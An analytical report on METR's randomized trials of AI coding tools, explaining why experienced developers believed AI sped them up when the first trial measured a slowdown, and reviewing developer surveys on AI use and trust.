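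Random assignment answers some of these objections. Tiredness adds noise but does not bias the comparison, unless developers tended to do one kind of task when they were fresh. None reported doing so, though Becker and colleagues concede that they cannot rule it out. The regression can estimate an average effect even if AI does not affect everyone equally. Recht's doubts about the exact interval are harder to dismiss, and they matter because its lower end is so close to zero. He also asked METR to publish the data for others to analyse, which METR has since done. He does not dispute that people were far too optimistic about AI.

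**The developers didn't know Cursor well enough.** Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, noted that 56% of them had never used it. He suspected that the trial mostly measured people who were just starting to learn a difficult tool. The developer with the most reported Cursor experience, over 50 hours, was faster with AI.

Becker and colleagues looked for a learning curve in several ways. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial had a similar slowdown to those who had not. Leaving out up to the first eight tasks each person did with AI made little difference. The slowdown also did not shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The exception was one developer with more than 50 hours, who took an estimated 25% less time with AI. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial.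 Combining the two changes the estimate for experienced users to roughly no effect.

Nate Rush, who led the trial with Becker, gave Willison further reasons for doubt. Some earlier trials had found speedups among people with no more experience with their tools than METR's developers had, and over 90% of METR's developers were used to prompting language models. He also pointed out that heavy users of AI may get worse at working without it, which would make the measured speedup larger even if they worked no faster with AI. But he agreed that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial provided little evidence about those.

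A commenter on Mowshowitz's article who had advised METR on the statistics added that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at Cursor by the end. The experts forecast a large speedup while working from an early figure that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor before, so if it is very hard to learn, the experts didn't know that either. Mowshowitz still considers inexperience the best argument against the result, but agrees that it doesn't explain the lack of improvement over 30 to 50 hours. The trial makes a short learning curve unlikely as the main cause, though a long one could still be.

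Developers timed their own work and knew which tasks involved AI, so they could have reported those times differently, even without meaning to. Becker and colleagues compared the reported times with the length of the screen recordings. For tasks that had both, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the reported times, so biased reporting is unlikely to explain the result.

About 12% of the changes had not been through review when the trial ended, so their recorded times were incomplete. The researchers filled in the average review time for tasks of the same kind. They then repeated the calculation with extreme assumptions, adding an hour to the unreviewed tasks in one group and nothing to those in the other. The slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which group got the extra hour.

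Hourly pay may also have reduced the incentive to hurry. It applied to both kinds of task, so it would explain the slowdown only if AI made it easier to waste time, for example while waiting for an answer. Becker saw nothing in the recordings that convinced him this was happening.

**The experiment encouraged people to overuse AI.** Several developers said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI when it wasn't productive. According to Newman, developers who described themselves as using AI normally completed 70 of the tasks, those experimenting with it completed 119, and those using it as much as possible completed 57. AI slowed the normal users too, but by less. Becker and colleagues see no clear difference between the groups, which are too small for a firm answer. Overuse may well have made the slowdown larger than it would be in everyday work, but there is no sign that AI would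 otherwise have sped developers up.

Developers might also have worked unusually hard on tasks without AI to outperform it. Newman argues that this effect should have worn off with the novelty, but the slowdown persisted.

**Some developers broke the rules or left tasks unfinished.** METR removed one developer from the trial for widespread cheating. Reviewers found the remaining developers using AI in three of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. Cheating and not using AI when it was allowed both make the two groups more alike, so they should make any effect look smaller and cannot create one.

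Unfinished tasks could be a more serious problem. If developers gave up on hard tasks when they couldn't use AI, the tasks they finished without it would be too easy for a fair comparison. But they left only seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it, and developers who finished everything still took 21% longer with AI. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the tasks had turned out to be too hard. They told METR that the ban on AI was not the reason.

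**The projects and people were unusual.** Becker and colleagues agree, and two of the five likely causes they give for the slowdown depend on it. Few developers work on a million lines of code that they have known for years. The developers also said the tasks were smaller than their normal work, and the trial left out duties such as reviewing colleagues' code and discussing designs. These differences are a good reason not to apply the 19% slowdown to beginners or new projects, but they don't cast doubt on the finding that AI slowed these developers.

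The sample may not have been typical even of experts on large projects. Nobody objected during recruitment to giving up AI on half their tasks, but one participant later said they would probably not join another such trial for that reason.

### What Becker and colleagues do not claim

Becker and colleagues say their evidence does not show that AI slows down most developers or people in other occupations, that it slowed these developers on every task, or that better ways of using the same tools would have failed. They say their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also expected that more reliable or faster AI could help even in the setting they studied.

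They already had some evidence that this might happen soon. In preliminary tests, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked without human help on issues from several of the same projects. The agents often got the central part of the change right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. An expert would still have had to finish the job, but the remaining work was more routine.

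The tools in the trial are now long out of date. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus, and Newman notes that none of them had adopted Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. By February 2026, METR thought that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, although it could not reliably measure the increase in its follow-up trial.

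## Why the developers did not notice that they were slower

The developers in the 2025 trial logged their own working time, so they had some evidence of the slowdown. Yet at the end they estimated almost the same benefit from AI as they had forecast at the start. Since METR published the results in July 2025, researchers, participants and commenters have proposed several explanations. METR did not design the trial to distinguish between them, and much of the evidence for them comes from personal accounts or from experiments on other kinds of work.

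### Two ways to get the saving wrong

A developer judges how much time AI saved by comparing how long she remembers the work taking with how long she thinks it would have taken by hand. An error in either figure can make her think she saved time. In the earlier example of a task that takes 120 minutes by hand and 143 with AI, the developer remembered the 143 minutes as 96. She would also believe she had saved 20% if she remembered the 143 minutes correctly but thought the work would have taken 179 by hand. The developers' answers don't show which mistake they made, because each gave only a single ratio.

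*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the two errors separately. It used 24 everyday tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding numbers or writing a thank-you note. One group predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take. A second group of 1,001 people, which partly overlapped with the first, did the tasks, and a randomly chosen subset had to use a chatbot. Participants rated effort on a seven-point scale.

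| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Effort by hand | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People predicted well how long they would take without AI, but the work with AI took twice as long as they expected. They thought AI would save 56 seconds. It saved 7.5 seconds, which could be chance (p = 0.07), and on the easier versions of the tasks it added 10 seconds. They were right about how much effort the task would take with AI, but overestimated how hard it would be without it.

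The forecasts in the METR trial fit the pattern for time, since developers underestimated how long tasks would take only when they could use AI. But estimates made after the work differ from forecasts, because a developer who has logged 143 minutes on a task with AI has a record of that time but not of how long the task would have taken by hand. The estimate for working by hand may therefore be the less reliable one.

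### Easier work that feels shorter

An hour of easy work may feel shorter than an hour of hard work. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) suggests that people may mistake saved effort for saved time. A task can take a long time with AI and still feel effortless, so they may assume it was quick. Another possibility is that people cannot vividly picture what working with AI involves, so they underestimate how long it will take.

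Some participants in the trial found the work easier with AI. One told Becker and colleagues that it "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a web browser engine written in JavaScript, described his nineteen tasks on his website, domenic.me. When he had to write many similar tests, getting the agent to do all the work became a kind of game, which he enjoyed more than typing the tests himself. He didn't think this was faster, but he wrote that AI had felt like a speedup while slowing him down.

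AI can make work feel much easier without making it much faster. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who had to use AI reported 26% less effort than those working by hand but took only 8% less time. It is less clear whether coders mistake ease for speed. A third participant in the METR trial noticed no difference in effort. A commenter on a participant's post about the trial had heard people say that AI saved them no time but let them use less mental energy, so at least some users can tell the difference. At BNY Mellon, Chen and colleagues found nearly 400 developers who were very satisfied with Copilot but reported that it saved them only 30 minutes a week. More than 100 others reported saving over two hours a week but were neutral or dissatisfied.

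METR collected data that could test whether developers believed AI made them faster because it made the work feel easier. Developers rated the effort of every task from 1 to 5, so researchers could check whether those who found working with AI easiest also overestimated its speed the most. Becker and colleagues base their discussion of ease on interview remarks and on how many developers kept using Cursor, neither of which shows that ease caused the mistaken belief.

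### Time that developers overlook

Waiting for an AI to answer may not feel like work the way typing code does. If developers don't count the time they spent waiting, prompting and reviewing when they recall a task, AI will seem faster than it was.

Ruben Bloom, who worked on the code of the web forum LessWrong in the trial, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he would look at Facebook or X while a prompt was running and stay there long after the answer was ready. He thought this had used up much of his gain from AI in the past, though he was more careful during the trial. Another participant also browsed X while waiting, but one said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. Denicola found that the screen recording kept him from getting distracted, so developers may lose more time this way when nobody is recording them.

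Overlooked waiting and reviewing probably can't explain the whole gap. Judging roughly from the recordings, a developer would spend 19 minutes of the 143-minute task reviewing, cleaning up and waiting. If she forgot all of that, she would remember 124 minutes, still slightly more than the 120 the task would take by hand. To remember only 96, she would have to forget another 28 minutes of prompting, idling or other work.

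Developers also seem to notice the time they spend reviewing code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time and found that 69% thought they spent less time on their development tasks overall. By the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks on which developers did not, on average, report spending less time. One participant complained of spending more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. Developers can notice the time spent reviewing and still give it too little weight, but this evidence makes it harder to argue that they don't notice it.

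The extra work AI creates may also come too late for developers to connect it with AI. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes interview research by Starr and Storey in which AI made work smoother at first and harder later, when developers had to debug code they hadn't written. That could distort opinions of AI over months. It explains less of the METR result, because developers in that study spent about as many minutes testing and debugging with AI as without it.

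### A forecast that experience does not correct

A developer never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI, so she can't check her forecast and may keep it. That would explain why the estimates at the end were so close to the forecasts. It would also fit Peng and colleagues' trial, where people who had only seen a demonstration of Copilot estimated the same gain as its users.

Task times vary so much that a 19% slowdown is hard to notice. Without AI, one of Denicola's bug fixes took six minutes when he had estimated 20, and an infrastructure task took 90 minutes when he had estimated 60. With AI, a task he had estimated at half an hour took more than four hours. He warned against reading much into any of these, since the last might have taken even longer without AI.

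A developer can get the missing comparison by timing her own work with and without AI. Kling's *AI and Software Productivity* quotes the method of Mike Judge, a programmer with 25 years of experience. Judge estimated how long each task would take without AI, flipped a coin to decide whether to use it, and recorded when he started and finished. According to the extract in jmason.ie's *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), AI slowed him by a median of 21%. After six weeks he could rule out a large speedup, such as 2x, but the slowdown could have been due to chance. He estimated that he would need four more months of data to tell whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down.

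Based on METR's margin of error for 246 tasks, we estimate that a developer who timed 60 similar tasks using Judge's method could easily get a result that was off by a third in either direction. Even if AI actually slowed her by 19%, she would have about a one-in-seven chance of measuring a speedup. A developer who relies on memory, without flipping a coin to assign tasks or logging her times, has much less evidence.

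People can believe that an AI is helping them when it is not. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI would read their stress through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, but no AI adjusted anything. The second of two experiments analyzed data from 75 people, who did 40 puzzles with this sham AI and 40 without. They expected to solve about 24 with it and 21 without, but they solved about 24 both times, so their mistake was to underestimate how well they would do alone.

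After the puzzles, participants still rated the sham AI above no AI. Both ratings had dropped, but by about the same amount, so experience did not correct the difference. Participants reported that their workload was, if anything, slightly higher with the sham AI, which suggests that people can believe AI helps them without finding the work easier.

The effect was less consistent in the first experiment, which had 255 people in three separate groups. The webcam story did not significantly raise expectations there, but expectations did rise with a simpler story that the puzzles became easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. Participants could have checked that claim as they went along, yet they still rated their performance higher than the control group did, despite solving no more puzzles.

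Warnings may not help much. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told some people that an AI would make them worse at telling letters apart. Again there was no AI, but people's expectations still stayed high. However, METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, later gave lower estimates of AI's value than other technical workers did.

Using a real chatbot did not correct people's beliefs about its speed either. In another experiment, with 592 people, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two short tasks with AI and others do them by hand. Everyone then did two easy tasks with AI optional. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, and those who had started by hand chose it for 27.7%. Those who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working by hand was faster, although people who chose AI took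 about seven seconds longer.

These experiments apply only partly to coding. Word puzzles and spelling checks take seconds or minutes, and the participants were online volunteers with little reason to care how fast they were. Professional developers know their work far better and have weeks to form a view. But the experiments do show that a belief in AI's help can persist despite direct experience, which seems the hardest part of the METR result to believe. No one has tested whether each METR developer's final answer followed her own forecast more closely than her own measured times. The similarity of the averages does not establish this, because some developers may have become more optimistic and others less.

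### Memorable successes

Developers may also judge AI by its best moments. Quentin Anthony, the participant who gained most from AI, described language models as "a big dopamine shortcut button that may one-shot your problem". In a passage quoted by a commenter on Bloom's post, he asked whether people keep pressing a button with a 1% chance of fixing everything, and said he enjoys it more than the gruelling alternative. This resembles a slot machine, where an occasional win keeps people playing through many small losses.

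Once Denicola had refined his prompt for long enough, the agent would write three or four tests in a row that needed no changes. Then it would go wrong in some bizarre way and he would have to restart the session. He saw how much time this had wasted when he reread the reports he had written after each task. Bloom, who was more doubtful that AI had slowed him down, had not reviewed his own data.

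Developers may remember a problem that AI solved in one attempt and forget five minutes lost here and there, though failures can be memorable too. Denicola recounts with some relish how Gemini kept adding a constant that the web standard didn't contain. Anthony's account is also more useful for understanding why people keep prompting than why they misjudge the result, and AI did speed him up. To test whether selective memory explains the misjudgment, researchers would have to compare the episodes developers recall with those on their screen recordings. Becker and colleagues asked in the exit interviews where AI had seemed to help and where it had seemed to slow people down, but they don't compare the answers with the recordings.

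### More to show for the time

If AI leads a developer to do more than she planned, she may compare the time she spent with the time the larger job would have taken by hand. One participant told Becker and colleagues that without AI he would have put less work into getting some Python tooling right. Another made tedious changes that he might otherwise have skipped. Others said AI didn't affect the size of their tasks, one of them because he already knew how he should make each change.

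In this case, the developer's belief might be correct. If AI saved 20% on the 143-minute task, the finished work would have taken 179 minutes by hand, which is 49% more than the original 120. That is close to the 47% increase in code on tasks with AI. If all the extra code took proportionally more work, developers would have been almost exactly right about the time saved on the work they ended up doing, and the trial would have measured something different from what they estimated.

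That is too generous to the developers, since the increase could be due to chance and the extra code may not have done anything more. Still, even a modest increase in real work would close some of the gap. Becker and colleagues do not say whether the developers who reported larger tasks also believed that AI had saved them more time. That comparison would test this explanation directly.

AI can also make people overrate their work. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Usually the weakest performers overrate themselves most, but with AI this pattern largely disappeared.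 *Beyond the Steeper Curve* argues that when people use AI, the quality of the output no longer reflects their ability, so they lose a clue they normally use to judge themselves. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, so carelessness is an unlikely cause.

This is weaker support for a perception gap in coding than it may seem. Fernandes and colleagues asked people how many answers they got right, not how long they took, and overrating a score is different from overrating AI's contribution to it. If people also overrated their scores by four points when working alone, their estimate of AI's three-point benefit would be correct. Coders also get more feedback than test-takers, from automated tests and reviewers.

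AI does not always make people overconfident either. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test. Those without AI scored 0.93 points higher than they had predicted, and those with AI but no added feedback or reward scored 0.53 points higher than predicted. The differences between the study's five groups could be due to chance.

### Is the gap an artefact of the survey?

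The belief that AI saved 20% comes from sixteen developers' answers to one question, which some of them answered weeks after their last task. Becker and colleagues asked how much AI had decreased or increased the time it took to complete the issues in the experiment. They told developers to enter 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if half as fast, and 1 if it had made no difference. Given this wording, the developers are unlikely to have meant that AI made the work easier or the result better. A developer could still have answered from a general feeling, but only by ignoring fairly explicit instructions.

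Developers gave their forecasts as times for each task, which is further evidence that they believed AI would save time. The forecasts don't show what developers believed afterwards, but they make it less plausible that the final answer was about ease or value rather than time.

The interviews may have biased developers' estimates towards their earlier forecasts. METR's interview outline included a question about what effect developers had expected AI to have, followed by one about what effect they now thought it had had. Interviewers didn't ask everyone every question, but a developer who had just recalled an optimistic forecast might well have given a similar estimate.

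Developers may also have been thinking of work outside the trial when they estimated how much AI sped them up. Bloom kept tasks out of the trial if he considered them too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also kept out large, open-ended new projects, where he thought the speedup might have been greater. If he and others included such work in their estimates, they could have been right about AI in general but wrong about the tasks in the trial.

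The sample is too small to show that any particular developer was wrong. When a commenter told Bloom that his memory was "unambiguously wrong", he replied that METR's estimate for him ran from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup. A modest saving is well within that range. The finding applies to the group, and the size of the group's gap is also uncertain. The confidence interval for the slowdown, from 2% to 39%, puts the gap between 22 and 59 percentage points, before allowing for any error in the survey answers.

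A larger study in medicine suggests that the problem isn't limited to METR's survey. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes research on 252 physicians who used AI to draft their notes. Heavier use of the tool was associated with somewhat less time on notes, and 86.5% of the physicians thought they were spending less time on documentation. But those who thought so were no more likely to show a measured reduction than those who didn't.

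## Rising use and falling trust in developer surveys since 2023

Surveys track how the opinions of tens of thousands of developers change from year to year, but they don't time anyone's work, so they can't measure the gap between how much developers think AI speeds them up and how much it actually does. In a widely quoted series of surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, the share of respondents using AI rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, while the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 42% to 33%.

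The rise in use is large and steady, but the fall in trust is less certain because Stack Overflow asked different groups of people the trust question in different years.

### The Stack Overflow series

From 2023 to 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2024 and 2025, it also asked, "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development work. The 2023 survey also included a question about trust in the tools' accuracy.

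| Year | Survey responses | Use AI | Trust its accuracy | Distrust it | Who answered the trust question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 90,000 | 44% | 42% | 27% | Users and people planning to use AI |
| 2024 | About 65,000 | 62% | 43% | 30% | Apparently only current users (37,302) |
| 2025 | Over 49,000 | 79% | 33% | 46% | Users and non-users (33,244) |
| 2026 | 30,903 | 83% | New question | New question | 14,304 people |

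The 2023 shares for use and trust come from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023), and the share for distrust comes from Wright's *Developers* (2023). A Stack Overflow press release (2023) put trust at 48%, which doesn't match the company's own results. The later figures come from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), except for the 83%, which appears in Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

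The trust figures for 2025 include people who did not use AI, but those for 2024 apparently do not. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question, close to the roughly 37,600 who said they used AI. In 2025, 33,244 people answered it, almost as many as the 33,662 who answered the question about AI use, and about 21.5% of that year's sample did not use AI.

If users in 2025 had answered exactly as users did in 2024, and every non-user had expressed distrust, the 2025 survey would have shown 34% trust and 45% distrust, almost exactly what it did show. Assuming that every non-user distrusted AI is extreme, since about a quarter of them planned to start using it soon. If 70% of non-users distrusted AI and 10% trusted it, the published totals would imply that 39% of users trusted it and 39% distrusted it. Trust among users would still have fallen, but much less than the published figures suggest.

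The same problem affects the fall in favourable opinions of AI tools, from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025. The 2024 figure covers only people who used AI tools or planned to, whereas the 2025 figure also includes the 16% who did neither. If hardly any of that 16% viewed AI favourably, which is quite likely, including them accounts for nearly the whole drop.

Answers to another question in the same surveys suggest a smaller change. Stack Overflow asked how well AI tools handle complex tasks, and in 2025 it added an answer for people who didn't use AI for such tasks or didn't know. Among those who gave a rating, the share who rated AI as good was 36% in both years, but the share who rated it as bad rose from 43% to 48%.

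In *A look back before we look forward* (2026), Stack Overflow suggests that a new neutral option redistributed the answers on trust in 2025. But 27% of respondents had already chosen a neutral answer in 2024, and 31% in 2023. Trust also fell by about ten points among both professionals and people learning to code, so a different mix of those two groups doesn't explain the change. Stack Overflow publishes the individual answers, so researchers could settle much of this by calculating trust in 2025 for AI users alone.

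In 2026 Stack Overflow asked "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" and offered new answers, most of which put conditions on that trust. Of the respondents, 48% trust AI when they can easily verify the output, and 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks. Another 16% trust it for many tasks but not for important work decisions, 7% trust it for important decisions as well, and 12% do not trust it for most work tasks.

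Stack Overflow concludes that 87% of developers had some trust in AI in 2026, up from 31% in 2025. The 2025 results page gives 33% instead of 31%, and the two years' questions are too different to compare. A developer who trusts only output that she can easily verify might well have answered "somewhat distrust" to the 2025 question. The 2026 figure could be 7%, 23% or 87%, depending on which answers count as trust.

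It is also unclear how many non-users answered in 2026. Only 0.5% chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools", although about 17% of those who answered the question on use had no AI tool. If few non-users answered, the 2026 survey is the best evidence that users have become more negative. It found that 62% viewed AI tools favourably and 22% unfavourably, whereas only 6% of users and prospective users viewed them unfavourably in 2024.

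The samples differ in other ways too. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Stack Overflow also changed its question about AI use in 2026 to "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?", so the rise from 79% to 83% is approximate.

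Developers have been turning to AI for answers they once looked up on Stack Overflow. In the company's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visited the site less often for simple questions. Those who have stopped visiting are less likely to see the survey, and they may be the people who trust AI most. If so, the survey would understate both use of AI and trust in it.

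### How use and distrust can rise together

Even if trust did fall, developers could still have good reason to use AI more. The trust question is about whether AI's output is accurate, while developers decide whether to use AI based on whether it seems worth the trouble. In the earlier example of a change that takes 60 minutes by hand, an AI that gives a usable answer 80% of the time cuts the average to 37 minutes, even though the developer checks every answer. She could use that tool every day and truthfully say that she doesn't trust its output.

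Developers seem to limit AI to work they can check. About two thirds of those using AI for development in 2026 used it to write code in areas they already knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live software. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) likewise reports that developers still decide what reaches production by checking code manually. Familiar code is easier to check, but the METR trial found larger slowdowns on it, at least with the tools of early 2025.

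Employers may also push people to use tools they doubt. In *Agents on a leash* (2026), Stack Overflow reports that the share of people using agents daily at work rose from 14% in its 2025 survey to 37% in a smaller survey in April 2026. The share was 50% among senior executives and 28% among academic researchers. Stack Overflow suggests that researchers and students lack the productivity goals that encourage use in companies. But 38% of students used agents daily, close to the 40% of developers who did, and executives usually set such goals for others.

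A more direct test would be to ask people whether they feel obliged to use AI. DORA, a Google research programme that studies software teams, asks this in its *Survey Questions*, with answers from "Not at all" to "Extremely". Comparing those answers with the same people's trust in AI could show whether pressure keeps sceptics using it. Habit is harder to detect in a survey, because people who use a tool out of habit can usually think of another reason for using it.

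New users can lower average trust in AI without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 62 out of 100 developers use AI, and 43% of those users trust it. Then 17 more start using it, perhaps after holding back because they doubted it, and only 20% of them trust it. The share of users who trust AI falls from 43% to 38%.

Alternatively, people may lose trust because they use AI more and see more of its mistakes. In the 2025 survey, 66% of respondents reported frustration with AI solutions that were almost right, and 45% with the extra time it takes to debug AI code. Those figures show that many respondents encountered errors, but not that the errors lowered their trust.

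If exposure to errors were the main influence, we might expect the heaviest users to trust AI least. Several surveys found the opposite:

- In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 71% of daily users had a favourable view of AI, compared with 62% of all respondents.
- In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38% of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 47% of weekly users.
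- *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) also found that trust rose with use, though only weakly.

*How developers split roles* interprets this as developers learning to trust and rely on their tools. The pattern fits equally well if people who trust AI choose to use it more, or if disappointed users cut back. In the same survey, 58% of respondents were concerned about becoming too reliant on AI, and heavier users were no less concerned. About 36% said they often trusted their tools more than themselves.

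*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* surveyed the same 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, so new users entering the sample can't explain the changes it found. The engineers continued to say that AI made them more productive, but their experience of the work got worse, most clearly in their ability to concentrate without interruption and in the mental effort they needed.

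The study therefore shows that people can keep believing in AI's benefits while some of their other opinions of it worsen. It doesn't show that they came to trust AI's accuracy less, since the ratings were about productivity and experience. It also included only people who were using AI on both occasions, so it left out anyone who had given up in frustration. The Stack Overflow data can't separate growing doubts among existing users from the doubts of new users, because each year's survey draws a new sample.

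### Claims of hours saved

Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, asks developers directly about the time AI saves them, and their answers have changed much more than those in Stack Overflow's surveys. *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that 38% of developers said AI saved them any time in 2024, and 99% said so in 2025. *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) reports that 68% were saving more than ten hours a week.

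A year later, the share had dropped to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI.

For a developer who works 40 hours a week, saving ten hours means the same work would have taken 50 hours without AI, a 20% reduction. Developers in the METR trial believed AI had saved them the same proportion of their time. At BNY Mellon, however, most developers reported saving less than an hour a week with Copilot. The two surveys asked about different things, since Atlassian's covered all uses of generative AI across the working week, but the gap is still large.

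Atlassian's samples changed between its surveys. An earlier study with the research company DX covered just over 900 developers, according to DX's *Developers lose a full day per week due to inefficiencies*. For its *State of Developer Experience Report 2025* (2025), Atlassian surveyed 3,500 developers and managers with Wakefield Research. Better tools may explain some of the jump from 38% to 99%, but it is hard to believe that almost every developer who gained nothing from AI in one year was saving time by the next.

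We also can't tell from the fall in 2026 how much developers' beliefs changed unless Atlassian asked similar people the same question in both years. If their beliefs did change, developers may have become more realistic, or they may have started comparing their week with last year's, when they already had AI, rather than with a week without it. The work of supervising AI may also have grown. InfoQ reports that engineering leaders spend even more time than developers managing and correcting AI output.

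Atlassian's figures are self-reports, so they don't show that the real savings shrank. By early 2026, METR thought AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier. If that is right, and developers really were claiming smaller savings, the gap between perceived and real savings would have narrowed.

Agreement between different groups of respondents doesn't make such figures more reliable. In 2025, managers reported time savings similar to those their teams reported, which Atlassian took as a sign that managers understood their teams' use of AI better. But managers, like developers, can't observe how long the work would have taken without AI, and they may repeat what their developers tell them.

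Survey publishers can also report a vague answer as a claim about productivity. Stack Overflow reported in 2025 that AI had had a positive effect on the productivity of 52% of developers, but the survey had asked whether AI had changed how they completed their work. A developer whom AI had slowed down could also have answered yes.

### Distrusting the output while believing in the speed

A developer can doubt that a given piece of AI-written code is correct and still believe that the whole job takes less time with AI, including the prompting, checking and correcting. Another might accept everything an AI writes and still notice that waiting for it takes longer than typing.

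Experience also corrects developers' beliefs about AI's accuracy more than their beliefs about its speed. Failed tests and colleagues' reviews often expose errors in AI code, so developers can learn how far to trust it, but they get no similar check on how much time it saves them. Falling trust could therefore mean that developers have learned more about AI's accuracy without correcting their estimates of its speed.

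The METR trial is the clearest example of developers who were cautious about AI's code but still misjudged its effect on their speed. They accepted less than half of the AI's changes, and most of them read every line.

In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, many people must also have doubted the accuracy of AI agents while believing that agents saved them time. Of 28,930 respondents, 87% said they were concerned about the accuracy of information from agents, which leaves about 3,800 who weren't. Of the 12,823 people who rated the effects of agents on their work, about 9,000 agreed that agents had reduced the time they spent on specific tasks. Even if all 3,800 unconcerned people were among those 9,000, more than 5,000 of the 9,000 must have been concerned about accuracy. This assumes that the people who rated agents' effects also answered the accuracy question. The survey can't show whether those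 5,000 were wrong about the time.

*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* found a similar combination among 57 developers at a technology company in May 2025. Forty-four of them reported a productivity gain of at least 25%, although a large share of users kept only a quarter to a half of the code AI generated. They might be right, since discarding code wastes little time if AI produces it quickly, but only if they counted the time they spent reading the code they rejected.

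Growing distrust can even widen the perception gap. In the example of the 60-minute change, the developer averages 37 minutes with AI, a saving of 38%. If she becomes more suspicious and spends ten more minutes checking, the average rises to 47 minutes and the saving falls to 22%. If she still believes she saves 38%, she overestimates the saving by about 17 percentage points. The extra checking may be well worth the time for the errors it catches.

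Trust in AI's output affects how carefully a developer checks a change before merging it, whereas her belief about how much AI speeds her up affects whether she gives it the task at all. A survey that finds low trust is therefore weak evidence that developers are cautious about how much work they give to AI. Questions about speed, such as those in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, measure the belief behind that choice more directly.

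## The second METR trial and the loss of its comparison group

To check what developers believe about their speed, researchers need some of them to work without AI, but by late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to. METR had started a second trial in August 2025 to see how newer tools performed. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the trial's results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), called them unreliable and said they would redesign the experiment.

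### Design and raw results

Ten of the sixteen developers from the first trial came back, and METR recruited another 47. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. As before, developers described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and then recorded their own working time. METR (2026) paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

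| Group | Time change | Confidence interval | A 60-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect, so neither result shows that AI saved time. The difference between returning and new developers could also easily be due to chance.

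The evidence that something changed between the trials is better. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, a swing from +19% to −18% would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the effect had stayed the same. But this compares all sixteen original developers with the ten who agreed to return, who worked on different tasks for a third of the pay, so better tools may not fully explain the change.

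Some coverage overstates the trial's success, and some understates it. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains about posts that present the 18% as a new finding. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* claims that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part, but 57 developers did take part.

METR's summaries also differ in emphasis. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models, while the full account calls the same data very weak evidence for the size of any improvement. The full account relies on conversations with participants for its view that AI probably helped more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but the first trial gave good reason to distrust such self-reports.

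### How each problem distorts the estimate

Most of the problems METR describes probably made AI look less helpful than it was, but some could work in either direction.

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect the most from AI decline to take part | Too small |
| Developers withhold tasks they don't want to do by hand | Too small |
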